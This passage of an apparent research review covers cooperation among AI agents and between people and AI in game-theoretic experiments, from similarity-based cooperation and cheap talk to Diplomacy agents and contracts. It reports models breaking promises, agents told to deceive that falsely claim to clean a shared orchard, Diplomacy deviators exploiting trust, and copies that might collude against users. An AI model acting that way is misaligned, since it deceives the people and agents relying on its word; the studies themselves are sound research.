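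The models' disagreements resemble those among Hofstadter's friends. At 80% similarity, Claude Haiku cooperated in one answer after calculating an expected payoff of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. In another, it noted that both agents were rational and had the same dominant action, so both should defect. GPT-5.4 mini drew the same conclusion even at 100% similarity. Kimi K2.6 worked out that the two actions were tied at 50% similarity. It cooperated in one answer and defected in another, reasoning that the worst outcome of defecting was better than the worst outcome of cooperating.

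An agent that defects against a copy of itself may still understand the situation. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98% of 407 questions about situations such as meeting a near-copy or facing an accurate predictor. Random guessing scores 40%, according to Epoch AI. A model this capable can presumably follow the arguments for both cooperating and defecting, so its choice would depend on which decision theory it accepts. Kundu and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which more capable models leaned further towards evidential decision theory.

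Training could push models the other way, because ordinary reinforcement learning favours defection even when a model plays against copies of itself.

### Other games

Kundu and colleagues tried four other games. In a three-player game, each player could keep one unit or put it into a pool, which grew by half before the players shared it equally. The predicted threshold is again 50%, but only Gemini contributed at high rates, starting at 60% similarity. DeepSeek's and Gemma's contribution rates never exceeded 42%, and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether. In a small Traveler's Dilemma, Gemini behaved much as before, while Gemma cooperated only at 100% similarity, and then only about 60% of the time.

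In Stag Hunt, most models already cooperated without a similarity score, and the score mainly had an effect when it was low enough to make them stop cooperating. In Chicken, most models swerved about 90% of the time without a score and almost always with one. But at 0% similarity, Gemma always went straight. The reasoning was that a completely different partner would do the opposite, so there was no risk of a crash.

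### When the number means little

The evidential argument works only if the similarity score is evidence of how the partner will decide in this game. Many of the models didn't account for this. Kundu and colleagues repeated the test, telling the models that the score came from one of ten sources, including moral dilemmas, career interests and random coin tosses. They urged the models to think hard about the source's relevance, but the source made little difference. Gemini and Claude Haiku responded even to scores based on coin tosses or dice. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored those scores, but still cooperated some of the time when the score was 100%.

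Kundu and colleagues then measured real similarity between five of the models, using 150 questions from each of four tests. They calculated one similarity score from how often two models' answers matched. They got a second score by having a model read its partner's answers and explanations and judge how similar the two were. The models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma knowing only the score. The table shows average payoffs, where 1 is mutual defection and 2 is mutual cooperation.

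| Test | Score from matching answers | Score from the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Decision theory | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert-level exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models' answers on the exam rarely matched, but the models judged themselves very similar and cooperated for that reason. A high similarity score can also mislead when it is accurate. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level, so a partner that cooperated because of a high similarity score based on moral dilemmas would earn nothing against it.

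Behaviour in similar games would be a better signal of how alike two agents are. Cuhel, Za and Panos (2026) found in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* that models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy when the partner's choices matched their own. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), agents infer how similar a partner is from records of past play, and those that plan carefully settle into stable cooperation. In the underlying theory, from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an agent predicts its own actions and its partner's together, so its plan to cooperate is evidence about what a similar partner will do.

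Players have an obvious incentive to fake any such signal. As with published code, cooperation breaks down if a player can make a policy that always defects look like a copy of its partner's. Kundu and colleagues therefore warn against using signals that nobody can verify. Agents that really do think alike can also collude against their users or all make the same mistake at once.

Similar agents may also hold different positions in a game. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent can run the same model, but they have different options and payoffs, so neither can choose an action by following the rule "do the same as my copy". The equilibrium concept of Kundu and colleagues and the theorem on equal payoffs both cover only symmetric games.

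Even in a symmetric game, the best outcome may require the players to act differently. Hofstadter imagines an offer of a billion dollars to twenty people, valid only if exactly one replies. If they all reason to the same definite answer, nobody wins. Their best strategy is for each to reply with probability 1/20, which gives about a 38% chance that exactly one does.

Similarity can spread doubt as well as trust. In another of Hofstadter's examples, twenty people each get $1,000 if nobody presses a button. If anyone presses it, those who pressed get $100 each and the rest get nothing. Holding back is better only if each of the others has less than about an 11% chance of pressing. A player who wavers slightly and knows the others think the same way must assume they are wavering too, which is a reason to waver more. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and suspects that quick thinkers would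 be more prone to it than slow ones.

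## People who can talk with an AI partner in a repeated dilemma

People usually can't read an AI partner's code or assume that it thinks as they do, but they can talk with it. This is normally *cheap talk*: messages that don't directly affect payoffs, bind no one and can't be verified. Talk alone can't make selfish players cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can help in a repeated one, where cooperation may already be an equilibrium and the players only need to expect it of each other.

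Talking could help in several ways. The players can agree on an equilibrium, which removes doubt about what the other will do. They can make promises, which people often keep even when they would gain by breaking them. If cooperation breaks down, they can also restore it by talking. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) tested whether talking still helps when the partner is a language model.

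### Chatting with GPT-5.2

Each of the 234 participants, from student pools at two British universities, played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. In each round, both players earned 30 points if they both cooperated and 17 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator 0. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. A point was worth 8 pence, but only one randomly chosen game counted for payment. Participants earned an average of £14.89, including £5 for taking part.

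GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, played against 180 of the participants, who knew that their partner was an AI. Some couldn't chat with it, some could chat for three minutes before each game, and some for two minutes before every round. The AI had no memory of earlier games. The other 54 participants played against each other and could chat for 40 seconds before every round.

A player who defects against grim trigger gains 7 points once and loses 13 in every later round, so cooperation can be an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least 35%. At 80%, it also survives a good deal of doubt. Suppose a partner uses grim trigger with probability *p* and otherwise always defects. A player then expects

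- from grim trigger: 150*p* + 68(1 − *p*)
- from always defecting: 105*p* + 85(1 − *p*)

Grim trigger is better if *p* is above 17/62, or about 27%, so participants needed only modest confidence in the AI for cooperation to be worthwhile. The table shows how often they cooperated.

| Partner and chat | All rounds | First round of each game | Last three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% | 58% | 55% |
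| AI, chat before each game | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% | 89% | 83% |
| Person, chat before every round | 76% | 83% | 80% |

One conversation before the game raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added less than one point. Participants cooperated about 8 points more with the AI than with another person, but this difference was just short of statistical significance and shrank to 3 points in the last three games.

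In both comparisons, the participants who chatted with the AI were at Lancaster, while those who played it without chat or played another person were at Birmingham. A difference between the two groups of students is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points, but it could explain a gap of 8.

The AI behaved much the same with and without chat, opening with cooperation in about nine games out of ten or more. Without chat, cooperation broke down at some point in 64% of games, and the participant almost always defected first. With chat, it broke down in 27% to 32% of games, and the participant usually defected first.

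### How the conversations helped

The results fit the idea that talk helps players agree on an equilibrium. Most of the effect appeared in the first round, before participants had seen their new partner act. Before a game, 98% of the AI's contributions to the chat set out a rule for the whole game, and about half set out tit for tat. Participants therefore knew that the AI planned to reward cooperation and punish defection, which amounts to a conditional commitment that nothing enforced.

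Promises could have had the same effect on the first round. In the chats before a game, 39% of participants' contributions included a commitment to cooperate, and people may feel bound by what they have said, even to a machine. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the effect to coordination alone, but they didn't ask participants what they expected the AI to do, so they can't separate the two explanations. They also mention a 2025 study by Niszczota and colleagues, in which communication raised people's cooperation with language models in one-shot games. The AI can't retaliate later in such games, so agreeing on a repeated-game equilibrium can't explain that increase. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having the AI announce its plan to people who can't reply, and so can't make a promise.

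The evidence that talk repairs broken cooperation is weaker. In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, but between people, Dvorak and Fehrler found that chatting before every round raised cooperation by about 11 points compared with chatting once. The extra chat made no difference with the AI, and Anwar and Georgalos suggest this was because the AI caused so few problems. But cooperation still broke down in more than a quarter of the games with chat, so the extra chat had opportunities to repair it.

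Accidents may be a better explanation. In Dvorak and Fehrler's game, one action in ten came out as its opposite, so a player who tried to cooperate could look like a defector. Talking can clear up that kind of misunderstanding, which couldn't arise in the game with the AI. Chat before every round may still have softened the response to real defections, since the AI punished a defection for an average of 2.4 rounds without chat and 0.85 rounds with it.

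### Promises, threats and strategies

Anwar and Georgalos report that when participants promised to cooperate if their partner did, they kept the promise in 94% to 98% of the cases that could be checked. Participants carried out threats to punish a defection in only 50% of 108 cases.

However, these figures are mainly evidence about GPT-5.2, because they combine what participants and the AI said, and the AI made nearly all the conditional promises and threats. In the condition with chat before every round, which the 108 cases come from, participants made only about 14 of the 558 threats.

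The 50% rate also doesn't show that the AI was bluffing. It covers threats made just after the partner had defected, and measures how often the speaker defected in the next move. If the AI warned a participant not to defect again and then gave them another chance, the warning would apparently count as a threat it failed to carry out.

There is much less evidence on whether people do what they say they will. When participants could chat with the AI before every round, they told it 26 rules that could be checked and followed 22 of them. When people played each other, they cooperated after 85% of the chats in which they had made a commitment and after 78% of the other chats, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

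Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which mix of strategies best explained the participants' choices.

| Strategy | AI, no chat | AI, chat before each game | AI, chat before every round | Person, chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit for tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
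| Other | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

Constant defection almost disappeared once participants could talk. When they could chat before every round, the most common strategy was tit for tat against a person and unconditional cooperation against the AI.

The fall in tit for tat is statistically significant, but the rise in unconditional cooperation isn't quite. The strategies are also hard to tell apart here, because until someone defects, a player using tit for tat or grim trigger makes the same moves as one who always cooperates. Only 16% of the rounds in the chat conditions with the AI came after a defection, so many of the apparent unconditional cooperators may have been ready to retaliate if the AI had defected.

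### The machine penalty

Most earlier experiments found that people cooperate less with machines than with other people. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024) call this the *machine penalty* in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) still describes it as a recurrent finding.

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) give the clearest account of its cause in *Algorithm exploitation*. They had people in the United States play one-shot games without chat, against either a person or an AI that cooperated as often as people do. In the Trust game, the first player can trust the second, who then either shares the gains equally or takes everything.

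| Game | Cooperation with a person | Cooperation with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |

Participants were more willing to exploit the AI than a person, even though they expected both to cooperate about equally often. Distrust therefore doesn't explain the gap in cooperation. In Stag Hunt, where exploiting a cooperator brings no gain, the difference wasn't significant. In another game, people who took advantage of a kind partner felt much less guilty if the partner was an AI.

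Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found that people cooperated less with ChatGPT even when it was deciding for a real person who received the payoff. Participants cooperated in 49% of Prisoner's Dilemmas when ChatGPT made the other person's decision and 56% when the person did. This suggests that people exploit machines not only because they think nobody loses by it. Distrust did play a part here, since participants rated the AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people. Anwar and Georgalos cite two more studies from 2025, by Engel and colleagues and by von Schenk and colleagues, in which cooperation fell when people knew they faced an AI.

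The penalty doesn't appear in every country. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the American games in Japan. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated 41% of the time with people and 42% with an AI. They also felt worse than Americans did about exploiting an AI.

### Whether to say that the partner is an AI

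One way to avoid the penalty is to hide the fact that a machine is playing. Bonnefon and his co-authors describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues that used a 50-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Pairs of people who each wrongly believed the other was a machine cooperated less than pairs who knew they were both human, and the gap didn't close over time. There was no penalty for machines that passed as human. Similarly, Dvorak and colleagues found no drop in cooperation when participants didn't know whether ChatGPT was making the decision, even though they expected others to use it.

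Hiding that a partner is a machine has drawbacks, though. Codes of ethics for AI typically include the rule that machines should never pass as human, and Karpus and colleagues (2021) warn that people who can't tell which partners are human may start exploiting humans too. When people know their partner is a machine, making it seem more human, for example by giving a robot eyes or recorded laughter, usually doesn't raise cooperation.

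Conversation might be an honest way to increase cooperation. In *Cooperating with Machines* (2017), Crandall, Oudah and colleagues gave a learning algorithm a set of scripted messages. According to Anwar and Georgalos, these roughly doubled mutual cooperation, bringing it to the level seen between people. But participants in that experiment didn't know they were playing a machine. In a later experiment, people who knew they were chatting with GPT-5.2 cooperated at least as much as people who chatted with each other. Since everyone who played GPT-5.2 knew what it was, that experiment can't show whether disclosure still reduced cooperation.

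### Why people may have cooperated with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos conclude that the machine penalty disappears with communication. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because no participants played another person without chat, so there may have been no penalty in their game to begin with. In Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, people who couldn't chat cooperated with each other 26% of the time, compared with 49% for people facing the AI, though the accidental defections in that game make the comparison unreliable.

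If the penalty comes mostly from a willingness to exploit machines, it should shrink when exploiting them leads to a loss. Defectors keep their gain in a one-shot game, but those who defected against GPT-5.2 could expect it to retaliate, and it usually told them so in advance. Repetition alone is probably not enough, because the penalty persisted through the 50 rounds of the 2019 experiment. A partner that opens cooperatively isn't enough either, since many participants who couldn't chat with GPT-5.2 defected against it anyway. Hearing a clear rule from a partner that then followed it may have made the difference.

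In *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly*, a study of 1,152 people, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) report that language models overcame the penalty when they acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically. This pattern would fit the explanation above, because people can safely exploit a purely altruistic partner.

But talking doesn't always remove the penalty. The 2021 paper by Karpus and colleagues mentions an openly artificial robot that talked with its partners. People cooperated with it less than with each other, even though it achieved more efficient cooperation than people managed among themselves.

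The difference in participants may also matter, because British students in 2026 were probably more used to chatbots than the Americans in the 2021 study. However, Dvorak and colleagues found that experience with ChatGPT did not significantly reduce the losses caused by people's reactions to it.

### A partner that talks well and then defects

Anwar and Georgalos tested one model with one set of instructions, and participants had only about £10 at stake. A more important limitation is that the AI rarely defected first. Other models may be less reliable, since language models sometimes break promises they make to each other. Training can also teach a model to exploit others through conversation, as it did with the agent described earlier that persuaded a larger model that scissors beat rock.

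If an AI promised to cooperate and then defected in every round, a person using tit for tat would get nothing in the first round and 17 points in each later one. A person who always cooperated would get nothing in any round. The experiment can't show which of these two people the participants would have resembled, because GPT-5.2 so seldom defected after promising to cooperate.

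## Promises between AI agents that nothing enforces

AI agents that work for different people will often tell each other what they plan to do, but nothing will force them to follow through. According to game theory, such cheap talk can carry information if the speaker and the listener want similar enough things, which they don't in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

### When cheap talk can carry information

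Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. In a simple version, one agent knows how many hours a job needs, with every number from 0 to 100 equally likely, and a second agent decides how many hours to allot. The second agent wants to allot exactly what the job needs, but the first wants 10 hours more. If the second agent believed exact figures, the first would always add 10, so the second can't trust them.

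The first agent can still be honest if its message is vaguer. Suppose it says only whether the job is "small", meaning under 30 hours, or "large". The second agent then allots the middle of the range, which is 15 hours for a small job and 65 for a large one. If the job needs exactly 30 hours, the first agent wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. It prefers 15 for any shorter job and 65 for any longer one, so it gains nothing by lying.

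If the first agent wants *b* extra hours, the same calculation puts the dividing line at 50 − 2*b*. When *b* is 25 or more, the line is at or below 0, so the agent would call every job large and its message would convey nothing. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, draw the same lesson from this model and from a 1996 article by Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin. The 2026 paper adds that cheap talk also allows "babbling" equilibria, in which listeners ignore every message, so speakers have no reason to make them informative.

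In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who plans to defect earns 4 if the partner cooperates and 1 if not, so that player has as much reason to promise cooperation as one who plans to cooperate.

In Stag Hunt, by contrast, a hunter who promises to hunt stag does best to keep the promise if the partner believes it. But the promise doesn't prove that the hunter will hunt stag, because a hunter who plans to hunt hare also benefits from being believed. With the payoffs used earlier, that hunter gets 2 if the partner hunts stag and only 1 otherwise.

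### Agreements in Diplomacy

Researchers have used the board game Diplomacy to study AI negotiation since the 1980s. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and each tries to own a majority of the provinces marked as supply centres. Everyone moves simultaneously, and a unit often needs another's support to overcome resistance. Players therefore negotiate before each move, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

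In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) took agents that could not communicate and gave them two ways to make agreements. Under the simpler one, two agents could agree on peace for the next turn, which ruled out attacking each other's units or entering each other's supply centres. Under the second, each agent could propose an exact set of moves for itself and a partner, and they had a deal if both then chose the same proposal. The agents evaluated a deal by simulating the next turn with and without it, and looked for deals that balanced the gains to the two sides.

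Kramár and colleagues found that when agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not. They then made agreements non-binding and added *deviators*, which accepted a deal and then picked whatever move looked best, assuming the partner would keep the agreement. Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

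One defence was to make no more deals with an agent that had broken one. A stronger defence was to punish it. After agent *j* broke a deal with agent *i*, a *sanctioning* agent *i* chose moves to maximise

*V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ,

its own estimated chance of winning minus the deviator's. When most of the players were sanctioning agents, deviators won less often than they did.

Kramár and colleagues then tuned a deviator to do as well as possible against six sanctioning agents. The deviator kept its agreements until breaking one offered a large gain and the others had little strength left to retaliate. The best version kept at least 99.7% of its agreements and won only 1% to 2% more often than the sanctioning agents. With peace agreements, it first broke one on turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns. This resembles the last-round problem in repeated games, where promises are less reliable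 because little time is left to punish a breach.

The honesty isn't fully stable either. Punishing a deviator leaves the punisher somewhat worse off, so sanctioning agents that kept learning might stop punishing or start breaking deals themselves. Kramár and colleagues describe their population as only near an equilibrium.

### Cicero and later language models

Also in 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, which negotiated with people in ordinary English. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human players' average. Its language model wrote messages to fit the moves Cicero was planning at the time, but an agent that plans this way can still change its plan after sending a message.

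Whether that is dishonest depends on the definition. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) counts an unannounced change of plan as deception even if the speaker meant what it said, because the listener may still act on the old plan. The paper also disputes Cicero's reputation for trickery. Cicero played two dozen games with people, who marked the messages they considered lies. It won nearly every game but was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players.

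Cicero seems to have won mainly through tactics. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication added only 0.2 supply centres on average, which could easily be chance, while playing France instead of a middling country added 2.8.

Newer studies use general-purpose language models without special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had GPT-4o identify the promises that four models made and check them against the models' next moves. The models broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi K2) of their promises. All four broke most of their promises to support a unit or join an attack, but at most 30% of their promises to stay neutral.

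Some of these breaches were probably mistakes. A support order has to specify exactly which unit does what, and the models often got this wrong. In the study's main benchmark, the game rejected between 6% and 14% of a model's orders as invalid.

False announcements also aren't always betrayals. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a game in which agents declared their next moves and could attack one another. Their declarations were false 44% of the time when they had no permission to lie and 65% of the time when they had it. But in most of these cases, the agent either didn't carry out a threat or attacked a different target from the one it had named. At most 2% of all declarations were declarations of peace that the agent broke by attacking.

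### Announcements that the experimenters chose

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, measured who gains when a model departs from its announcement. They used six one-shot games with three to five players, including a shared fishery, a public fund and a restaurant bill that diners split equally. In each scenario, they told one of nine models what it and the other players had supposedly announced, and the model then chose its real action in private. They tested every distinct combination of announcements.

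On average, the models deviated from what they had announced in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. Shi and colleagues sorted the deviations by their effect on the model and on the group, assuming everyone else did what they had announced. The last column gives the average rate of each kind of deviation in scenarios where it was possible.

| Kind of deviation | Model's own payoff | Result for the group | Rate when possible |
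|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Higher | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | No higher | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No higher | No better | 19.3% |

GPT-5.1 then classified the models' explanations for 20,428 deviations. About half didn't mention the announcement. Only 16% called the deviation something like a lie or a betrayal, or reasoned strategically about the announcement. The share that didn't mention the announcement ranged from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini.

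Shi and colleagues conclude that most promise-breaking is unreflective pursuit of payoff rather than deliberate deception. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the prompt called for only brief reasoning. Even if a model had detected the conflict between its promise and its payoff, its written reasoning could easily have omitted it.

### Whether an assigned announcement is a promise

The experimenters, not the models, chose these announcements. No other agent was present to rely on them, and the prompt told each model to maximise its own payout. Many were also announcements a sensible agent wouldn't make. In one scenario, three fishers share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. The model has supposedly announced that it will catch two, and the others have announced four each. If everyone keeps their word, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. If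 the model catches one fish instead, it gets that fish and the others get four each. This counts as a win-win lie, though the other fishers would have little reason to object to it.

The 56.6% can be compared with the rate expected from an agent that ignored its own announcements. Such an agent would deviate half the time in the three games with two possible actions and five times in six in the three games with six, or 66.7% of the time on average. GPT-5-mini deviated at exactly this average rate, and its rates in the individual games match too. Most of the other models deviated less, so their announcements seem to have constrained them a little.

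Still, agents will sometimes have to act on commitments they didn't choose. An agent might take over a negotiation from another agent, or its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) might already have promised something. The other side relies on the promise no matter who made it, so an agent that ignores it could do real damage.

Shi and colleagues expected that models which break assigned commitments would probably break their own too. They tested this in a follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. Each agent made a private plan, announced an action and then acted. How often agents broke their word depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in Weakest Link, where the group's reward depends on the lowest effort any member makes and each agent does best by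 matching the others' effort. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.6% of its announcements in a game about whether to visit a bar that is fun only when it isn't crowded. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, the agent's private plan had already described the deviation more than 90% of the time.

The restaurant game, a Prisoner's Dilemma for several players, shows that these rates are a poor measure of cooperation. Each diner earns 3 if all five order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but a diner who alone orders the expensive dish earns 6.8. GPT-5.2 and Llama both broke their announcements at least 96% of the time. The GPT agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and earned 2 each. The Llama agents did the reverse and earned almost 3 each.

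Honesty didn't guarantee cooperation either. When Claude and GPT agents played together, at first nearly all of them announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one. By round 3 they truthfully announced the expensive dish, and they kept earning 2 each. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced it, and earned 0.02 per round while they earned 2.62.

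### Studies in which talk helps

Lorè and colleagues found that small models benefited greatly from exchanging messages. Pairs of agents running one of four open models played ten rounds of a two-player game, either in silence or with a one-sentence message from each agent before every round. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, a game like Chicken, and Harmony, in which cooperating is best whatever the partner does. Across 19,200 pairs, agents switched actions from one round to the next 63.8% of the time in silence and 18.9% of the time with messages. Agents that exchanged messages also cooperated more and earned 0.4 to 1.0 more points per round, depending on the game.

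This measures consistency rather than honesty, so an agent that promised to cooperate and defected in every round would count as perfectly stable. Without messages, more than four in five Qwen and Granite agents changed action after every round, even in Harmony, where they had no reason to defect. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, but by only 8 in Falcon and 15 in Gemma. They also helped somewhat less in Stag Hunt than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the opposite of what cheap-talk theory would suggest. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from making erratic models more consistent rather than from sharing information.

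In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) studied honesty directly by giving copies of one model, Gemma 3 12B, different instructions. Neutral agents only had to maximise their payoff, benevolent ones also had to avoid deceiving or exploiting anyone, and deceptive ones had to mislead others for their own benefit. The agents played 30 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one action in ten was reversed. After choosing an action, each agent wrote a message that its partner read before the next round.

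Neutral and benevolent agents almost never broke a promise to cooperate, while deceptive agents broke 84% of theirs. Messages also made neutral agents more forgiving. After both players had defected, neutral agents returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages and 9% without, probably because a partner could explain that a defection had been an accident. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the agents' payoffs to simulate replicator dynamics. Deceptive agents could sometimes take over the population when there were no messages, but when there were, they died out and benevolent agents usually took over.

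Talk had the opposite effect in a four-player game. Each round, a player could harvest apples from a shared orchard or clean up the pollution that reduced everyone's harvest. The table shows what a lone deceptive agent and each of its three partners earned per round.

| Partners | Deceptive agent, silent | Deceptive agent, with talk | Each partner, silent | Each partner, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
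| Three benevolent agents | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Three neutral agents | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |

In 43% of the rounds in which deceptive agents harvested, they told the group that they were cleaning or would clean. Their partners cleaned more often with communication than without it.

### What separates the findings

The results conflict less than they appear to. In the study with assigned announcements, each game was played only once, so nobody could respond to a broken promise. Theory predicts that selfish agents in such games will keep their promises only when doing so benefits them.

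Repetition helps most when players can punish only the agent that lied. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can stop cooperating with a partner who deceived it, and in Diplomacy it can attack that partner. In the orchard, the partners can stop cleaning, but that hurts them as much as the liar. The restaurant bill has the same problem, which may help explain why the GPT agents, alone or together with Claude agents, kept ordering the expensive dish for all ten rounds.

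The speaker's goals also matter. The neutral agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma were not told to be honest, but they could gain from lasting cooperation. The deceptive agents were told to mislead, so their success shows what a liar can achieve by talking, but not how often agents would lie without that instruction.

No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time. The orchard also differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma in its payoffs and number of players, and its messages go to the whole group instead of one partner. The studies of repeated play also used different models, and the same model can be honest in one game but not in another.

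### Messages that the listener can check

Examining an agent's internal activations could help check whether it means to keep a promise. Tirapongprasert and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's activations at the moment it chose an action. Among the deceptive agents' promises to cooperate, the classifier perfectly separated those the agent meant to break from those it broke by accident, though only 25 were accidental. The agents' written reasoning did not reveal the difference. But a company negotiating with a rival's agent is unlikely to have access to that agent's activations.

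Facts can be easier to check than intentions, but a party may refuse to prove a fact because the proof would expose something else. In an example from Di Giovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), Country 1 offers Country 2 a share of a disputed territory, and they go to war if Country 2 refuses. Only Country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak.

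Suppose, for example, that the territory is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and Country 2 would win a war with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak. A strong Country 2 expects 0.6 from war, so it won't accept less, while a weak one accepts 0.2. If Country 1 considers both equally likely, offering 0.6 earns it 0.4. Offering 0.2 earns it 0.8 if Country 2 is weak and 0.2 from a war if Country 2 is strong, an average of 0.5. Country 1 therefore makes the low offer, and war follows whenever Country 2 is strong.

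Country 2 can't prevent this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak country would say the same. It could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which Country 1 would then attack. A strong Country 2 expects 0.6 whether it fights or proves its strength and gets the higher offer, so even a small loss from such an attack would make it refuse inspection.

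Di Giovanni and Clifton solve this by making the disclosure conditional. Each country submits a commitment device, such as a computer program, that responds to the other's device. Country 2's device admits the inspectors only if Country 1's device commits Country 1 to leave the weak point alone and to offer, say, 0.7 to a strong opponent and 0.2 to a weak one. If Country 2 is strong, it gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and Country 1 gets 0.3 instead of 0.2.

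Their theorem covers any number of players. Each device reveals the player's private information to those who submitted the agreed devices, then plays that player's part of the agreed outcome. If one player submits something else, the others share their information among themselves but hide it from that player, and act to keep its payoff as low as possible. An outcome can be an equilibrium if it is feasible and gives every player at least what it would expect under this punishment. Players don't need a separate incentive to tell the truth, because the disclosures are verifiable.

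The devices in the theorem recognise only one another, so they are as fragile as the copy-matching programs described earlier. Di Giovanni and Clifton therefore also construct a version using programs that run each other, building on Oesterheld's FairBot. They acknowledge that current systems lack the transparency and commitment abilities this requires. Commitment is essential even when inspectors can verify everything. Without it, Country 1's promise to leave the weak point alone would itself be cheap talk, and Country 1 would have a reason to break it as soon as the inspectors reported back.

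## Changing the game with payments, mediators or fewer options

A partner's promise is easier to believe if the partner would lose something by breaking it. Players can arrange this by changing the game before they play it. They can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does, let a third party act for them, or give up some of their own options. These changes require something from outside the game, such as a court or an inspector, but they don't require players to read each other's code.

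### A contract that makes cooperation pay

A *contract* here is an enforceable agreement to make payments between players that depend on their actions. Suppose two players agree that anyone who defects pays the other 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out. The common payoffs then become:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| **Defect** | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

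With a payment of *t*, a lone defector earns 4 − *t* and the cooperator earns *t*. Cooperating is better against a cooperator if 3 > 4 − *t*, and against a defector if *t* > 1. Both conditions hold for any payment above 1, which makes cooperation dominant. Nobody defects, so no money changes hands.

The players must be able to transfer value to each other, which isn't always possible. Tewolde and colleagues note that someone who gives away an item they are attached to doesn't transfer its sentimental value to the recipient.

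Before most of this research used language models, several groups tested whether learning agents could use contracts. In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) let one agent propose a contract, which took effect if the others accepted it. They proved that if the agents can observe the whole game and the proposer has a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium maximizes the group's total payoff. Most other remedies leave mutual defection as an equilibrium.

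The proposer has a selfish reason to aim for the highest total. In the common dilemma, a partner who rejects the contract gets 1, so it should accept any contract that gives it slightly more. The proposer does best if both cooperate and the contract makes the partner give it almost 2, leaving the proposer with nearly 5 and the partner with just over 1. Tewolde and colleagues consider such unequal outcomes a weakness of the design.

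The experiments covered single-move games and simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), standard learning algorithms found behaviour that was best for the group once contracts were available, in tests with two, four and eight agents. Enforcing the contracts took no effort in these experiments, because the payments were transfers of reward inside the training program.

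### Promises that one player makes alone

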